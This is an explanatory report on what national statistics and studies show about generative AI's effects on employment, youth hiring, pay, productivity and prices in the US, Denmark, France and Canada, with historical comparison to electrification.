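For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but a good deal of reduced hiring, and the companies often got the most value when they reorganised jobs around AI. The interviewees were paying customers talking to their supplier, so firms that tried Claude and gave up are probably missing. The reports of reduced hiring are more credible because they are awkward for Anthropic to publish.

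Reduced hiring because of AI is also hard to identify from total headcount. S&P Global found that 994 of the 1,200 large companies in its global index employed fewer people in January 2026 than a year earlier, and only 153 employed more. It concludes that AI can't be the only cause, since the cuts were far more widespread than the reported gains from AI. A company that stops replacing people who leave will shrink whether its reason is AI, high interest rates or weak sales, and it doesn't have to disclose the reason in its annual report.

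## National statistics: jobs, pay and productivity since 2022

ChatGPT became available nationwide on a single day in November 2022, so most economists looking for its effects in national data compare occupations rather than places. If AI is replacing people, employment since then should have grown more slowly in jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, than in jobs where it can do little, such as roofing.

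Several of the best-known studies of AI and jobs combine employment records with a score for each occupation's exposure to AI, as Brookings describes. One widely used score is based on ratings of every task in the US Department of Labor's list. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and by half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which six count fully and four count by half, has an exposure of 40 per cent.

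The comparison works only if exposed and unexposed jobs would have grown at a similar pace without AI. That is doubtful because exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and several other changes also affected office jobs after 2021.

### American payroll records

The payroll company ADP serves firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied the firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

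Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young people who worked in each group in 2022, there are now about 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. The first number is 19 per cent lower than the second. This gap is larger than the 11 per cent fall in exposed jobs because it also reflects the growth in the others.

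The gap also overstates how many young people are out of work because of AI. For every 100 young workers in 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in other jobs. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen only to 98. Someone who wanted to be a programmer but became an electrician lowers the first number and raises the second, so the gap counts that person twice. Still, a fall of about 2 per cent is a poor result when employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent for workers aged 35 to 40.

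Older workers in exposed jobs have fared better. Employment grew by about 10 per cent among those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn on the job, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

The shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. The rate at which young people left these jobs fell at least as much as it did in other jobs. Reduced hiring can shrink this age group quickly because everyone in it turns 26 within four years. If a firm replaces only nine of every ten workers who turn 26, the group ends up 10 per cent smaller without any dismissals.

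Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate occupations in which users mostly delegate tasks from those in which they mostly work alongside the model. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds was about 10 per cent lower where delegation was one standard deviation more common. Working alongside the model had no clear link to employment in that age group, and was associated with about 2 per cent higher employment among workers aged 41 to 49. This is their best evidence that AI caused the fall in young people's employment, because high interest rates would not obviously single out young people in jobs where Claude users delegate. However, Anthropic's labels describe how people use Claude, which is a poor guide to whether anyone lost work.

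### What else happened to the same jobs

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. From 2022, an American tax change stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. Remote work may have made beginners harder to train and jobs easier to move abroad. People who graduated in these years had spent part of their education in lockdown.

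Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested most of these explanations. Their results changed little when they left out technology firms or computer occupations, which counts against over-hiring and the tax change as the main causes. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when the researchers allow for other differences between occupations. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that have used ADP since 2018.

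| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Education matters most. The gap halves, and could be zero, when occupations with similar shares of graduates are compared. This smaller estimate is closer to the truth if demand for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI, but if AI replaces the knowledge people acquire at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. These data aren't enough to choose between the two estimates, because the least exposed fifth contains no occupation in which more than 35 per cent of workers have a degree.

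The interest-rate test may also miss how higher rates affected software companies and consultancies, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods.

Offshoring is harder to rule out, because it affects many of the same jobs as AI. It can't explain the whole gap, though, since the gap also appears among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much more of the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis on the payroll data and still found an effect of AI exposure.

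The most serious objection, from Iscenko and Millet (2026), is about timing. Advertised vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Iscenko and Millet argue that firms stopped hiring in 2022 and that employment fell later as people left and nobody replaced them. Millet is chief economist at Google, which sells AI, but the vacancy figures come from the data company Lightcast.

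Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Their figures show that part of the decline was a return to normal. Relative to other jobs, the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points during the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so about 17 points of the loss go beyond a reversal of the pandemic gain.

A 2022 hiring freeze could still explain why the gap has kept widening. If firms cut junior hiring once and kept it at the lower level, the number of 22 to 25-year-olds they employ would keep falling for about four years. That period has only just ended, since someone who was 22 in spring 2022 turned 26 in spring 2026. Further widening in 2027 would be much harder to explain by anything that happened in 2022.

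### Whether ADP's firms are typical

ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points (with a margin of error of about 3 points) in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey.

The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where they show gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where the ADP records show a gap of 7 points but the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25 points faster than unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 answers explain some of the difference. The rest may be because young people who would once have joined a large company now work for a hospital or a school, or for a small business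 that ADP doesn't cover.

The evidence for an effect in offices is fairly good, but the 19 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against this and present their results as descriptions rather than estimates of what AI caused. A 2025 study by Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues for Yale University's Budget Lab measured how fast Americans were moving between occupations of every kind. It found that the mix of jobs had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had started before ChatGPT.

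### Denmark

Danish researchers, unlike American ones, can match people's survey answers about AI with official records of their pay and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, using monthly records up to December 2024. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

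Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for heavy users, for early-career jobs and for workers who said that AI had helped them a great deal. The result for the last group is one more reason to be careful with self-reported gains. People may well have saved time, but their hours and pay did not change.

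The work itself did change. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and many workers had new tasks, such as generating content, checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems. This is the clearest evidence in official data that AI creates new tasks. Total hours stayed the same, however, which suggests that new tasks need not mean more paid work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that some users moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few to raise average earnings.

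The Danish and American results are less contradictory than they seem. The Danish records stop before agents became common, although the American gap was already 13 points by 2024. A more important difference is that the Danish research compares AI users with non-users, while the American research compares occupations. The Danish design is worse at detecting effects that spread beyond the users. For example, if every Danish bank hired fewer junior analysts because it expected AI to take over their work, comparing banks that have chatbots with banks that don't would show no effect. Comparing analysts with nurses would show a large gap, but that gap could also reflect a property slump or anything else that made banks stop hiring. The Danish design is better at excluding such causes.

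### France and Canada

In *Generative AI* (2026), a post for the Banque de France (the central bank), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues used French records of when people start and leave permanent jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports the results. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include translators, journalists and word-processing operators, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts.

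The fall in hiring is partly offset because fewer young people are leaving too. Endings of permanent contracts fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Suppose that 1,000 contracts used to start and 1,000 used to end each year in an exposed occupation. After these falls, 720 would start and 770 would end, so the occupation would shrink by 50 people a year rather than 280. In a low-exposure occupation of the same size, 925 would start and 940 would end, a loss of 15. This probably explains why Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

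When there are few vacancies, the people who lose out are those who don't yet have a job. Employees who stay put keep their salaries, but the graduates who would have replaced them don't get those jobs. This barely shows up in a count of employees.

Canada has a similar shortage of openings, but there is little sign that AI caused it. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that were not. They caution that some patterns began before ChatGPT, and that the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States affected the same period. A second Statistics Canada study, in November 2026, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth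 hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

In the three months to November 2025, Canada's hiring rate was 22 per cent below its 2017 to 2019 average and its layoff rate was 9 per cent below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site. When hiring and layoffs are both low, newcomers to the job market suffer most, with or without AI. However, the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly struggle to find work. A weak market hurts all job seekers, and AI may also give employers a reason to leave certain vacancies unfilled.

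SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, lists several other studies that find weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022. That timing fits Iscenko and Millet's objection at least as well as it fits an effect of AI. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some office occupations, most plausibly by several per cent rather than 19. The studies agree much more closely that older workers have so far kept their jobs.

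### Pay

If employers need fewer people for a task, pay for that task should eventually fall, or rise if the remaining work is harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little effect on pay so far. After inflation, base salaries grew at similar rates in jobs more and less exposed to AI, across all age groups.

Average salaries can mislead when a firm stops hiring juniors. For example, if a team has five juniors on $60,000 and five seniors on $120,000, the average is $90,000. If three juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to about $103,000, although nobody got a raise. Looking separately at people who stayed with the same employer avoids this problem. Their base pay grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, and not only among the young, but the effect was small compared with the gap in employment. Among new hires, starting pay for young people had no clear link with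 exposure, and older people in exposed jobs did slightly better than others.

These results have several possible explanations. Employers seldom cut anyone's salary, so they may hire fewer people first and let pay fall later. Alternatively, following Autor and Thompson's work on expertise, AI may remove easy tasks from some jobs and expert tasks from others, so that the effects on pay cancel out in the average. The payroll data also leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in the best-paid exposed jobs, so they would show no change if a software company halved its bonuses.

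The Danish earnings records are broader, since they cover what people actually earned, and they also show no effect. Neither source supports the idea that AI has so far raised the average user's pay. If people do finish more work with AI, the gains have gone to employers or customers, or into work that nobody pays more for.

### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

The estimate of 200,000 American layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023 comes to roughly 5,000 a month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month, so AI would account for around 0.3 per cent of them.

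That number could be far too high or far too low, because employers choose which reason to give. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. An employer who wants to avoid a dispute with a union may not mention AI at all.

Such counts also omit reduced hiring, which accounted for the entire gap for young workers in the American payroll records. Unemployment claims are a better source than press releases because workers file them, so they don't depend on the employer's explanation. A 2026 study of California claims by Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence that exposed graduates were losing their jobs at a higher rate. But California has unusually many technology companies, which were also cutting staff for other reasons.

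### Productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. If AI lowers the labour needed for each unit of output, productivity should rise, first in the industries that use AI most.

Computer programming is the industry where national statistics most plausibly show an effect of AI. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that over the past two years programming employment has begun to fall in both France and the United States, while the industry's value added (sales minus what firms buy from other firms) has trended upward. More output from fewer people is what we would expect if AI were automating the work. We would also see this pattern if software companies had hired too many people in 2021 and let them go without losing sales, or if the AI boom had let them charge more. INSEE expects young people to bear much of the adjustment, as in the American payroll data.

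Even a large productivity gain in programming would be hard to see in national figures, because national productivity growth varies by much more from year to year. If an industry makes up 2 per cent of the economy and its productivity rises by 10 per cent, national productivity rises by 0.2 per cent. American output per hour fell in 2022 and grew by more than 2 per cent in 2024, when few firms used AI for their main work.

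Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points, by Acemoglu's method, to Anthropic's 1.8. Official figures can't yet test the low forecast and may never be able to, but they could test the high one, because an extra 1.8 points a year would roughly double the long-run American rate. A few good quarters would not confirm it, but several years of ordinary growth would be strong evidence against it.

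AI can also raise output without its use making anyone more productive. Data centre construction counts as investment in the national accounts from the day it starts, before the centres run any models. INSEE treats this spending as a boost to demand, separate from any supply-side gain, and warns that a sharp correction would have a major impact on the American economy. Strong growth in a year of booming investment is therefore poor evidence that AI makes workers more efficient.

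Other distortions make productivity look too low. Firms that adopt a new technology have to redesign jobs, train staff and rebuild their software. If ten people in a firm of 100 spend a year on this, its sales may fall by 10 per cent, which the statistics record as a loss of productivity, although the firm has built something useful. In later years that work raises the firm's output, and the statistics overstate the productivity gain. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this the "productivity J-curve" in 2021. By this argument the figures for 2023 to 2026 understate what AI will eventually contribute. The argument is reasonable, but it allows disappointing figures to be read as a good sign, so it is most convincing when there is separate evidence of the reorganisation, as there is for the Danish workplaces.

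### Prices

Lower prices for buyers would be the strongest evidence that AI makes work cheaper. Between February and April 2026, the Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two-thirds used generative AI, mostly in support functions such as administration. Of those, 31 per cent, or about a fifth of all the firms, said they had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years, but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly.

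French managers thus expect to save labour without cutting prices, which in Bessen's model is the worst combination for employment. They may be wrong, because a firm can hardly predict when a competitor will undercut it. But fierce competition made the cotton mills pass their savings on to buyers, and regulated professions and firms with loyal clients face much less competition. Savings in support functions are also small compared with most firms' total costs, so even a firm that passed them on in full would cut its prices only a little.

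Managers elsewhere in Europe do not seem to expect fewer jobs. Banque de France (2026) also analysed a euro-area survey and found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more heavily tend to expect faster employment growth, while construction and trade show no clear pattern. The reason may only be that successful companies adopt new technology sooner, as with the firms that bought robots.

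Official price statistics would probably not show a fall in the price of professional services, because statistical offices often measure the price of legal, accounting or consulting work by its hourly rate. If a lawyer charges €200 an hour and takes ten hours to draft a contract, the client pays €2,000. If AI cuts the work to five hours, the client pays €1,000, but the hourly rate is the same, so the index records no change in price. Because the lawyer's income has halved while the index has not changed, measured output also halves. The lawyer's hours have halved too, so measured productivity stays the same.

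If the lawyer uses the other five hours to draft a second contract, the figures show the same hours, income and output as before, although clients now get two contracts for what they used to pay for one. To measure this better, statisticians would need the price of a standard contract, but in most professions each contract is a little different.

### Electricity, computers and the speed of adoption

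A four-year wait for measurable effects would be short compared with earlier technologies. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade before slowing again.

Paul David, an economic historian, compared computers with electricity in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electrification did not noticeably raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s. By then electric motors supplied just over half of factories' mechanical power, up from less than 5 per cent around 1900. David found that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity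 in the 1920s.

Factories were slow to switch to electricity partly because a working steam engine was worth keeping, and partly because of how they first used electric power. A steam engine drives all its machines through shafts and belts, so mills had several floors and placed machines close to the shafts. Early adopters replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some coal. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new factories and a generation of engineers who knew how to design them. This history fits evidence from the 1890s that steam power itself accounted for less than half of the time saved by machine production.

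AI has spread far faster than electric motors did. An office needs only a subscription to use it, whereas a factory had to buy motors and often a building. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers used AI by 2025. In France, about 64 per cent of firms with 20 to 49 employees used it by early 2026, as did more than 80 per cent of firms with 500 or more.

However, those figures measure access more than use. Iscenko and Millet point out that by late 2025 only 12 per cent of large American businesses used AI to produce goods or services, according to the narrower question the Census Bureau asked at the time. A firm whose staff summarise emails with AI counts as an adopter, but like a mill with one big electric motor, it may not have changed who does which task.

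The fast spread may still shorten the delay. Firms can reorganise office work without tearing down a building, and agents can help by connecting old software systems, which used to be slow and expensive. A shortage of people trained to check agents' work could offset some of this effect.

When factories electrified, they installed motors first and productivity rose later, while manufacturing employment held up well. Since 2022, by contrast, hiring of young people in office jobs exposed to AI has weakened before any clear gain in national productivity. BNP Paribas dates the change in American employment trends to 2023 and links it to the arrival of generative AI because the two coincided. Coincidence is weak evidence, as the case of the hand-loom weavers shows, because most of the fall in their pay came before power looms were common.
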